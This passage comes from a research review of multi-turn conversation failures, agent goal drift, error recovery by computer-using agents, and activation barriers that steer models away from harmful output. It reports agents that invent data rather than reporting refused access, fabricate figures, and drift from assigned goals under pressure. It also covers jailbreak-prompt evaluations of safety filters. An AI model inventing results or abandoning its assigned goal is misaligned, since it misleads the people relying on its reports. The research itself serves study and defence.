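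Explicit corrections lowered GPT-5.5's score by at most four points. Switching tasks was harder, partly because the model had to work out which earlier details still applied. When Tack and colleagues restated the full current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries after a switch rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when the user stated everything at once.

### Is the model or the interaction at fault?

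Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute these failures to the interaction between user and model. They argue that a model trained to be helpful is right to offer a provisional answer instead of asking endless questions, and that it fills the gaps with what an average user would want. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess and only adds the next detail, which the model can easily take as agreement.

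They write the probability of a reply as

P(reply | conversation) = sum over intents of [ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation) ]

The first factor is how well the model carries out a request it understands, and the second is how well it works out what the user wants. If a model solves 95% of the tasks it understands but understands only 60% of them, it succeeds about 57% of the time. Liu and colleagues argue that conversation lowers only the second factor, and that larger models can't raise it because the necessary information is missing.

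One proposed remedy is a mediator, a second language model that reads the conversation and writes a complete request for the assistant. It follows rules drawn from earlier failures, such as using only facts the user supplied and ignoring the assistant's replies. GPT-5.2 scored above 90% when it received whole instructions and 48.5% when they came in pieces. Adding the mediator raised the second score to 72.6%. GPT-4o-mini gained 20 points from the mediator but only 3 from a memory system that retrieved earlier facts, so forgetting was probably not its main problem.

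The mediator's success is evidence against the claim that information is missing. The user has supplied everything by the last message, and the mediator recovers much of it from the same conversation that misled the assistant. The assistant then works from the mediator's request instead of the old conversation, so the gain may come as much from removing the assistant's earlier replies as from clearer wording.

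In Laban and Hayashi's results, models kept an average of 61% of their performance, with a range of 51% to 66%. Liu and colleagues instead describe a loss of about 60% in models of all sizes, which they cite as evidence that scale doesn't help. Li and colleagues point to later work that reduced the problem through further training. A model's early guess may be reasonable when the user has said little, but keeping that guess after receiving all the facts is a separate mistake.

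### Finding and repairing the faulty turn

Laban and Hayashi recommend starting a new conversation. A user can ask the model to consolidate everything the user has said so far, then paste the result there. Starting again throws away any useful work along with the mistake, so other researchers have tried to remove only the harmful parts.

Li and colleagues replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it answer the last message again. On pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failed conversations then passed, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed. The average gain across all models and tasks was only 2.7 points. Scores rose 22 points on tasks that required calls to software tools but fell 13 points on programming tasks, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful drafts. In a smaller comparison, filler as long as the original replies worked as well as the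 single word, so the gain did not come from shortening the conversation.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time and let the model regenerate everything after it. Of 157 failed conversations that were graded pass or fail, 48.4% succeeded after at least one of these replacements. This figure overstates the effect of the replacements, because the researchers tried about six per conversation and rerunning a model can change its answer even without a replacement. On 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, they compared each replacement with an unedited rerun and found an average gain of 8.5 points.

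A reply's position poorly predicted whether it did harm. Li and colleagues could identify the harmful replies only by trying a replacement for each one and checking the final answer, which an assistant can't do when it doesn't know the correct answer.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, estimate the location of the fault from a user's rejection. Their method, Loci, treats each exchange as a requirement that rules out some of the things the user might want. Suppose an assistant has recorded that a user wants a flight that leaves before 6 p.m., is direct and costs under £200. The user rejects the only flight that fits, so at least one requirement must be wrong. If each had a 90% chance of being right, Loci weighs the remaining flights like this:

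| Flight | Requirements it breaks | Weight | Chance that the user wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Time | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 32% |
| B | Time | 0.081 | 32% |
| C | Price | 0.081 | 32% |
| D | Time and direct | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 4% |

The probability that a requirement is wrong is the sum of the probabilities of the flights that break it. This is 68% for the time requirement, 32% for the price and 4% for the direct flight. Loci drops a requirement if this probability is high, asks the user to confirm it if the probability is moderate, and otherwise carries on.

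Morosini and colleagues tested this in a guessing game similar to Twenty Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B asking the questions. After a wrong guess, Loci took an average of 8.1 further interactions to reach the right answer. Checking the most recent requirements first took 20.2, and starting over took 41.8, probably because the model often misread the answers again. The model was also poor at finding its own mistakes. Recovery took 41% fewer interactions when Loci chose which requirements to check than when the model chose.

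Starting again came much closer to Loci in simulated bookings, where it took 3.2 interactions against Loci's 2.6. A user with only a few requirements can repeat them quickly. Loci also needs a finite list of everything the user might want, and assumes the user won't change their mind. The language models in these experiments had only about 8 billion parameters, so a frontier model might diagnose its own errors better.

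### Goal drift under direct pressure

Besides misreading a request, an agent can lose its goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, told them either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. News stories and emails then put pressure on them to pursue the other goal, without ordering them to switch.

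The drift score is the share of the budget an agent invests according to its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If an agent invests 80% correctly when undisturbed and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. With a simple statement of the goal, four models from 2024 ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the models that the stated goal was their only one nearly eliminated the drift.

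In a harder test, the agents were instructed to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested against its goal in 240 runs. Across the models, failing to sell unsuitable shares was a bigger problem than buying more of them.

### Taking over a drifted record

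In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and an explicit system prompt. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps under direct pressure. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let it continue the run for ten steps while the pressure went on.

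This second design tests recovery because it puts the agent in a displaced state and measures whether it returns. We can't learn whether an agent could return to its goal if it never leaves it. RoboRecover tested robot policies the same way.

Menon and colleagues also changed the score so that an agent could return to zero. At each step, drift is

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable shares − money in unsuitable shares) / total budget

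If the agent invests its whole budget, this is the fraction of the money in unsuitable stocks. Arike and colleagues had scored investments cumulatively, so an early mistake still counted after the agent corrected it.

The table also includes two other tests. In one, GPT-4o-mini's record contained a temporary goal that lasted 32 steps and ended ten steps before the new model took over. In the other, each model continued its own record after the experimenters reversed the goal in its system prompt. "Thinking" marks versions that reason at length before acting.

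| Model | Continuing the drifted record | Returning after the temporary goal | Adopting the reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Consistently returned | Consistently returned | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Consistently returned | Not consistently | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Usually knew the goal but struggled to return | Not consistently | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Usually knew the goal but struggled to return | Not consistently | Yes |
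| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generally drifted further | Not consistently | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Typically showed some drift | Not consistently | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Generally drifted further | Not consistently | No |

After the temporary goal ended, most models put new money into the right shares but kept the ones they already held, even though their instructions covered the whole budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) also returned consistently to the original goal when the temporary phase lasted 16 steps instead of 32.

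Most models recovered better in a second setting, a simulated emergency room. Their assigned goal was to put insured patients first, while deaths and messages from administrators pushed them to put the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over a drifted record from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues suspect that the task was easier. An agent can also reorder a queue in one step, whereas correcting a portfolio may take many trades.

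In this test, recovery meant going back to treating patients according to insurance status instead of medical need. Returning to an assigned goal therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour, just as returning to familiar states doesn't guarantee that a robot is safe.

The direct-pressure recovery test used a single drifted record, and ten steps may be too few for an agent that recovers slowly. The newest models Menon and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so we can't tell from their results whether the strongest models of late 2026 inherit drift. The fall in performance in piecemeal conversations, however, did reappear in GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

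### Copying the record or learning from it

Arike and colleagues think agents drift mainly because they continue the pattern in their context, so a long record of environmental investments makes another one more likely, whatever the system prompt contains. But an agent might also treat the record as evidence of what its employer wants. A new manager who inherits a green portfolio and letters praising it could reasonably wonder whether the written profit goal is out of date. Menon and colleagues likewise suggest that some drift may come from uncertainty about the intended goal.

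These explanations call for different repairs. Clearer instructions should help an agent that has misunderstood its goal, but an agent that copies its context may need someone to remove part of that context.

Arike and colleagues first tested whether distance from the instructions caused the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token, and drift was usually much lower. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. The drift score rose with the number of these strings in the context.

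Random strings carry no information about an employer's wishes, so this result supports copying as the explanation. But an agent that copies nonsense can't trade at all, so it also gets the maximum drift score. The test may therefore measure general disruption as well as drift. Most of the test's correlations with ordinary drift were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

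Qwen3-235B readily continued GPT-4o-mini's drift. Yet when Menon and colleagues added a user message that directly contradicted the system prompt, it followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT-5 family. If it had continued the drift because it inferred what people wanted, an explicit request should have influenced it more than a record of trades, so copying seems the better explanation here.

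GPT-5-mini struggled to return to its goal until Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included shares the model already held. It then returned consistently, so its problem was apparently an ambiguous instruction. The clearer prompt made little difference to most of the other models.

A more direct test would give agents the same drifted record and a note saying that the previous manager had misunderstood the job. The note should remove the drift if agents are treating the record as evidence, but much of the drift should remain if they are copying the pattern.

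## Do computer-using agents repair their own mistakes?

A computer-using agent changes files, forms and accounts, so its mistakes can persist after the conversation ends. Its success on a long task depends heavily on how many of these mistakes it repairs.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of its steps, and any unrepaired mistake ruins the task. Over 100 steps, it makes two mistakes on average. If the mistakes are independent, its chance of finishing with every mistake repaired is as follows.

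| Share of mistakes repaired | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98¹⁰⁰ | 13% |
| 52% | 0.9904¹⁰⁰ | 38% |
| 90% | 0.998¹⁰⁰ | 82% |

If mistakes came in clusters, more runs would escape them altogether and these chances would be higher.

### Errors repaired without help

For *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called ReInBench from 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents made 1,403 errors and repaired 725 of them (52%) unaided.

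An error counted as repaired once the recording showed that it no longer obstructed the task, whether the agent had undone it or worked around it. In one run, an agent searching for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It noticed one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the agent showed no sign of recognising its error and got past it by continuing with the task.

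| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 304 | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 339 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Websites only | 273 | 201 | 32.8% |

On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had a much higher repair rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64.4% against 43.8%). The website figure is harder to compare because it comes from a different model and agent program, and those recordings had no screenshots, which may have hidden some repairs. All four models are older than the strongest agents of late 2026, so current repair rates may be higher.

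Most repairs were quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the website tasks, though the slowest took 78 and 48 steps. Agents typically recognised an error within about a step, but the time they took to fix it varied more. These figures exclude errors that agents never repaired.

Of the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they repaired every error, 20.6% of those where they repaired none, and 18.0% of those where they repaired only some. The rate for partial repair could be lowest because those runs must contain at least two errors, while runs in the other groups may contain only one. Hard tasks also produce both more errors and more failures, so we can't tell how much of the 40-point gap is due to repair. The calculation above is too strict, because agents completed some tasks despite leaving an error unrepaired.

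After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. But the same pattern would appear without any learning, because an agent that repairs one error of a given type can already handle that type.

### Predicting which errors will last

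If most repairs take two or three steps, a supervisor could wait before stepping in, provided it could tell which errors would last. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF, a predictor that combines classifiers trained on past errors with a language model's judgement. It uses the task and up to five recorded steps, ending at the error. The table compares its accuracy on 238 new errors with that of two simpler methods. The first row follows from the number of lasting errors in each test set.

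| Prediction method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict a repair | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| Language model alone | 70% | 76% | 67% |
| ReCoF | 74% | 77% | 77% |

ReCoF flagged between 59% and 75% of the errors that persisted, depending on the model, and about three in ten of its alarms were unnecessary. It also requires a separate signal that an error has occurred. Duan and colleagues didn't test whether intervening after an alarm would have made the task succeed, and some persistent errors may be impossible to fix.

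### Returning to an earlier state

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter evaluation framework, ReTrace, which tests whether an agent can return a computer to the state it was in before a mistake. Comparing screenshots isn't enough, because a hidden settings file may have changed while the screen looks the same.

They therefore define transition-consistent recovery, in which the same later actions must give the same results. Let s be the earlier state, r the state the agent has restored, a the original next action, and T the function that gives the state after an action. The restored state passes if

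T(r, a) = T(s, a)

and the same holds for each action that follows. Suppose an agent working on a spreadsheet closes an unwanted window but leaves the wrong cell selected. The screen looks almost right, but if the next recorded action is to type a number, the number goes into the wrong cell.

Checking every intermediate state would be impractical, so ReTrace replays the rest of a successful run from r and checks whether the task ends up complete. It also requires the screenshots of r and s to have a similarity of at least 0.99 out of 1. Human judges sided with ReTrace in 63% of its disagreements with a version that lacked the replay test, and in 82% of its disagreements with a version that lacked the screenshot test.

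The test cases were made in four steps:

1. Record a model's successful run, replay its actions three times, and keep the run only if every replay succeeds.
2. Choose a step in the run as the state to return to.
3. From there, instruct the same model to go off course, usually for one step, or for five in a longer version.
4. Let the agent act for a limited number of steps, then test the state it ends in.

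In the first experiment, the agent continued its task from the disturbed state without being told to go back. The table shows how often it ended in the earlier state on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

| Model | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
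| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Bang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely try to restore an earlier state, but some of the low rates may reflect progress on the task. ReTrace tests only the final state, so an agent that closes the unwanted window and continues its work has left the target state again by step 10. This could explain why the rate falls as the number of steps rises for the three strongest models in the table, which would be strange if they were trying to get back and failing.

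When the agents received an explicit instruction to return, with a picture of the target state, their success rate rose by an average of 17.86 points across the Linux and Windows tests. They had some ability to go back that they weren't using. The agents also learned from the instruction that something was wrong and where to return to, which an agent in trouble usually doesn't know.

EvoCUA and UI-TARS, two models trained heavily on completing computer tasks, gained much less than the general-purpose models. Even with instructions, EvoCUA returned in only 0 to 4% of the one-step OSWorld cases in one set of tests, though it returned in 14 to 20% on Windows. Bang and colleagues suspect that training only on forward progress weakens the ability to go back. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B is much smaller than EvoCUA. But two specialised models are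 weak evidence, and the experiment didn't compare the same model before and after such training.

### Does going back help finish the task?

Bang and colleagues then added recovery to complete agents. After each step, a separate language model looked for errors. When it found one, the agent's own model had up to ten steps to restore an earlier state before the agent continued. The table gives success rates on OSWorld, with the spread over two runs.

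| Model | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 ± 0.7% | 71.8 ± 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8 ± 0.6% | 41.6 ± 4.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3 ± 1.6% | 15.7 ± 0.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9 ± 4.4% | 51.6 ± 2.5% |

The two gains and EvoCUA's loss are too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. In a separate test with three runs, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 39.4% to 44.3% with the best of four versions of the recovery instructions. With the other three, it gained less than two points.

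A failed return can leave an agent worse off than no return. After each recovery attempt, the system cut the agent's history back to the target step. If the attempt had failed, the history described a state that the computer wasn't in. In one case a terminal window covered the font menu, and the agent carried on as if the menu were still open. The same mismatch between context and environment misled agents when someone changed a file without their knowledge. EvoCUA did benefit when software restored the earlier state exactly, which suggests that its own poor returns were the problem.

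### Why the two repair rates differ

Agents repaired about 55% of their desktop errors in ReInBench, but in ReTrace they rarely returned to the earlier state unless told to. The results differ mainly because ReInBench accepts any route that resolves the error. For example, reopening an airline's site counts as a repair in ReInBench, but ReTrace would reject it if the original run had already filled in part of the form.

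ReInBench contains mistakes that agents made on their own, while ReTrace's are deliberate. Bang and colleagues kept a deliberate mistake only if the benchmark then marked the task incomplete, which it would do for nearly any half-finished task. Some of these mistakes may therefore have left the agent nothing to undo.

Neither standard fully covers damage outside the task. Suppose an agent saves a report over an unrelated file, then saves it again in the right place. ReInBench could count the error as resolved because the report is where it should be. ReTrace could miss the loss too, because the replayed actions never open the overwritten file.

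### Errors that surface late

A typical repair in ReInBench happens within a few steps of the error. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied longer tasks, which averaged more than 60 steps and often involved several programs. In one, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and, at step 14, made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the invented figures were in both a saved memo and a draft post, so correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong.

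Hu and colleagues found the decisive error in each of 619 failed runs. They restored the computer to its state between 0 and 25 steps after that error and let the same agent continue from there. The table shows how often the agent then completed the task.

| Model | Unaided | Told that there was an error | Told where the error was |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
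| Kimi-K3 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |

These models are newer than those in ReInBench, but their rates are lower because this collection, like LIBERO-RECOVER for robots, excludes errors that agents repaired on their own. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the tasks from a normal start, so its failures came from the few hardest tasks.

Finding the error was a bigger obstacle than knowing that one existed, but agents still failed in most cases when told where it was. When the error was in a program the agent had since left, unaided agents returned to that program in only 33% of runs. Agents told the location returned in 93% of runs but completed the task in only 9%.

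Recovery also depended on the kind of error. When agents took over immediately after the error, 33 of their 48 unaided recoveries were from slips such as a misplaced click, which show up on the screen at once. None were from planning errors, which leave the screen looking normal.

The six agents tested could see only their last 20 screenshots. They recovered in 5 of 247 cases 20 steps after the error, and in none of 180 cases after 25 steps. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the agents no longer seeing the original error, but a difference of five recoveries is weak evidence for a sharp boundary.

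Recovery gets harder as more steps pass after an error, even while the error is still in view. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents take over at most five steps after an error. Qwen3-VL-Plus, one of the best, completed 46.1% of tasks when it took over after one step and 33.5% after five. Recovery also depended on more than noticing the error. GPT 5.1 noticed about 34% of errors both alone and with Jedi, a smaller model that handles the clicking. But when it took over one step after an error, it completed 16.5% of tasks alone and 44.2% with Jedi.

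Training on recoveries helps agents repair their mistakes. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 successful recoveries, which raised its recovery rate from 0.35% to 10.3% and its success from normal starts from 9.2% to 24.5%. The same amount of training on error-free runs raised normal success only to 13.8% and left recovery at 0.35%. Recovery started so close to zero that any harm from training on error-free runs would not have been detectable. Too much recovery data can hurt. Bu and colleagues got their best results when recovery data made up 10% of the training set, and at 30% their agent did worse than with none.

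### How the error message reaches the model

Some mistakes produce an error message, and the right response depends on the message. An agent should repeat the same request if the connection was lost, correct the request if a field was empty, and stop and tell the user if access was refused. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested whether 13 open models respond differently to the same error text depending on how it reaches them.

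When the error appeared in the result of the failed tool call, as it normally does, five of the first six models repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. When a note in the user's message reported the error instead, those five nearly always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors. A sentence of advice, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed", also helped. With identical advice, the note still worked better than the tool result in four of the six models.

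The note could also do harm. Its first version replaced the record of the failed call, and Llama-3.1-8B then never stopped after being denied access (0 of 60 cases), even when told not to call any tool again. When the record was kept and the note followed it in a new user message, the model again stopped in 59 of 60 cases. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message, 2% when the note replaced the record, and 100% when the note followed the record in a new message.

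In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that very small models become more likely to make a call after it fails, because the failed call is now in their context to copy. Woo and colleagues reported that the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Replacing the exact call with a description of it removed 76% of the effect. Copying also seemed to explain much of the goal drift that models inherited from another agent's record.

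Woo and colleagues then built the new-message form into the software that runs the model, and that software had to detect errors by itself. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of failing tools, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The software gave correct advice for only 29.8% of these errors. A program given the type of every fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher. On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the change made no measurable difference.

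The change clearly improved honesty in a small test with a coding agent. When a data service refused access, the agent with the change reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the change, it reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with the other, and in many of the remaining runs it wrote a results file with invented data.

Advice to retry a call is risky when the call changes something. A payment request that times out may already have gone through, so a second attempt could duplicate the payment. The controlled experiments used tools that only read data, and the software does not check whether a call is safe to repeat.

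### The proposed recoverability law

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a formula that predicts how much an agent loses through poor recovery from failed tool calls. They define expected recovery regret (ERR) as

ERR = (agent's expected loss) − (best possible agent's expected loss)

Each step that ends in an unresolved failure adds 1 to the loss, plus a smaller amount for the tokens used. A discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. The proposed law estimates this regret from an efficiency score, ES:

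ES = (success rate) / (1 + λC)

ERR ≈ (1 − ES) / (1 − γ)

C is token use on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much it matters. With λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a recovery method that succeeds in 61.5% of runs with C = 0.44 has an efficiency of 0.615/1.22, or 0.504. The predicted regret is then 4.96, and the measured regret was 5.02.

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu tested the formula on four benchmarks with four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Its predictions were within 5% of the measured regret for the five recovery methods they compared.

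This close agreement is hard to interpret. Nobody knows the best possible agent, so they measured regret against the best recovery method they had tested. That method should therefore have zero regret, but the lowest regret in their main comparison is 1.87, for their own system, FORTIFY. Either the reference was a method missing from the comparison, or they didn't measure regret as they defined it. They acknowledge that the shared reference may account for part of the agreement and that they haven't repeated the test with a different reference.

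The derivation doesn't explain the agreement either. It gives an upper limit on regret, with an unknown constant absorbed into the units. That limit could justify claiming that regret falls as efficiency rises, but not that the two numbers should match within 5%. Two other ways of combining success and cost ranked the methods in the same order, with average errors of 15% and 19%.

The formula also assumes that the pattern of failures stays the same and that costs vary little. When Vuddanti and Chittiprolu increased the variation in cost, measured regret rose well above the formula's prediction. An online service that changes its data format would break the assumption about failures.

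Even where the law holds, it describes averages over many runs, so a supervisor can't use it to predict whether an agent will repair the error it has just made. Measuring the efficiency score also requires running the agent through failures first. The loss counts failed steps and tokens, so a duplicate payment adds no more to it than a failed weather lookup that used as many tokens.

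## Can barriers and reachability filters steer a language model?

The software that runs a language model can overwrite the model's activations before each new token, so it can move them into any chosen region at once, whereas a drone below its minimum altitude has to climb back. Finding a region that corresponds to good behaviour is the hard part.

Researchers have drawn such regions around a model's activations, around the course of a conversation and around the effects of an agent's actions. (Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead apply a barrier filter to the token the model predicts.)

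### Forecasting an offensive reply

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) adapts reachability analysis to text generation. In its method, BRT-Align, the state z is the model's activations at one layer for the latest token. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates the probability c that the text so far is offensive. The margin is ℓ = 0.5 − c, so the text fails once c reaches 0.5.

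The value of a state is the worst margin still to come:

V(z) = min over the rest of the reply of ℓ

A small network learns V from recorded replies, using the discounted safety Bellman equation without its maximum over actions. Because the maximum is left out, a negative value means only that the model will write something offensive if nobody intervenes, so a correction may still help. For the braking car, whose equation includes the maximum, a negative value means that no driver could prevent the crash.

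The filter does nothing while V is above a threshold. When V falls below it, the filter tries random changes to the activations, up to a maximum size, and applies the one that gives the highest V.

As a monitor for Llama2-7b, the network flagged 98.5% of offensive replies but also 25% of inoffensive ones. On BeaverTails, a standard set of test prompts, 14% of Llama2-7b's replies were offensive, so about six in ten alarms would be false at these rates.

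Karnik and Bansal report that warnings came an average of 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive words. However, the figures they list show how far into a reply the first warning came (7 to 12 tokens), so the lead time is unclear.

The table covers only prompts that led the unsteered model to give an offensive reply. It gives the share of those replies that became inoffensive with BRT-Align and with the better of two earlier methods.

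| Model | Best earlier method | BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 48.4% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 38.0% | 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.4% | 67.4% |

The classifier that defined failure also scored these replies, so the table shows how often steered replies passed it. Some passed without making much sense, including one that asked how the reader would feel in the shoes of a 5000-millimetre snowstorm. The classifier detects only offensive language, so polite misinformation counts as safe. Karnik and Bansal don't prove any limit on the trained network's errors.

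### Learned barriers on activations

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) replaced the random search with a barrier condition. They recorded a model's activations during safe and harmful replies, then trained small networks b₁, b₂ and so on. Training pushes all the networks' outputs to be non-negative during safe replies and at least one to be negative during harmful ones. They labelled every token of a harmful reply as harmful, including its innocent opening words, which gives the barriers some ability to predict harm before it appears.

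Their method, BarrierSteer, treats the change in activations from one token to the next as a step, z_t − z_(t−1). If b(z_t) is negative, the method finds the nearest step u that satisfies

∇b · u ≥ −α b(z_t)

and replaces the activations with z_(t−1) + u. The left-hand side is the rate at which b rises along the step. This is the same kind of quadratic program that kept the drone above its minimum altitude. With one barrier the solution is a simple formula, and the correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token.

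Suppose b was 0.5 at the previous token and would now fall to −1. With α = 0.01, the corrected step has to raise b by 0.01, to about 0.51, so the filter cancels the step out of the region. If the activations were already outside, they return slowly, because b recovers only about 1% of its shortfall per token.

Several barriers can be combined into one:

B = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + … )

B never exceeds the smallest individual barrier, so if B ≥ 0, all of them are non-negative. In one test, Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on different kinds of harm. The share of harmful replies from Qwen2-1.5B fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and to 0.9% with all 14 combined.

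They proved that the corrected step always satisfies the barrier condition for B. If the assumed local model holds, the activations then stay in the region where B ≥ 0, or approach it exponentially if they start outside. The theorem is about the learned region, so it would hold even if the barriers were trained on the wrong labels.

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (2025) has a similar result for an idealised model that changes continuously. Controlling only the first token is enough to make any function that meets mild assumptions a barrier function. Finding a valid barrier is the main difficulty for a vehicle with weak brakes, but with this much control almost any function is valid, even one unrelated to harm.

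Whether the learned region matches harm therefore has to be tested by experiment. Tran and colleagues used adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. The table shows the share of these prompts that produced harmful replies, without and with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Nine familiar kinds of prompt | One new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
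| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

All the harmful requests were new, but nine of the ten kinds of prompt had also supplied the training data. On three of the four models, BarrierSteer helped much less against the tenth kind, which was absent from training and adapts to the defence. Some of the difference may be because these prompts are stronger, since they also worked more often on undefended models.

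A larger α gives stronger corrections. The table shows the cost for Qwen2-1.5B.

| α | Harmful replies to the new kind of prompt | Harmless requests refused | Score on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 57% | 28% | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 3% | 77% | 37.8% |

At α = 1 the model was safer mostly because it did little that was useful, like the hopper that stayed safe by not moving. Even at α = 0.01, its score on arithmetic problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Three other methods that edit activations caused almost the same drop, so something in the shared test set-up may be responsible.

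### A guaranteed margin in an idealised model

An ordinary barrier lets a system run along the edge of its safe region, where a small error can push it out. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) designed a filter that keeps the system a minimum distance from the edge. They built on the continuous model in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, which treats a network's successive layers as moments in time.

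The filter adjusts only the first token's activations, but the toxicity score depends on the last token's. An adjustment therefore affects the score only indirectly, through the attention layers, much as braking changes a car's speed before it changes the distance to an obstacle.

Let h be the gap between the toxicity score and its limit, and let ε be the smallest gap allowed. The filter uses a penalty that grows without limit as h approaches ε:

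P(h) = ln( h / (h − ε) )

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 1.10 at h = 0.15 and 2.40 at h = 0.11. When the gap is smaller than a chosen target, the filter lowers the penalty towards its value at the target. Singh and colleagues proved that the gap then never drops below the smaller of the target and its starting value.

The proof assumes a smooth toxicity score and adjustments of any size, applied continuously. It also requires that the score not be rising too fast at the start, and that the system stay in states where adjusting the first token still affects the last one.

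The filter was tested on a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with two tokens, each a point on a circle. The target gap between them was 0.3. Over 150 runs, the median smallest gap was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for an ordinary barrier filter. In two runs the gap fell below the 0.1 margin, possibly because the program adjusts the token in small steps rather than continuously. The new filter used about 56 times as much control effort as the ordinary one.

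Disturbances quickly reduced the advantage. In the harsher of two reported tests, 65% of runs crossed the toxicity limit itself, compared with 78% for the ordinary filter. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models.

### A floor under the assistant persona

Developers train chatbots to answer as a helpful assistant, but a conversation can draw them into a different persona. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for this change in the activations of three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

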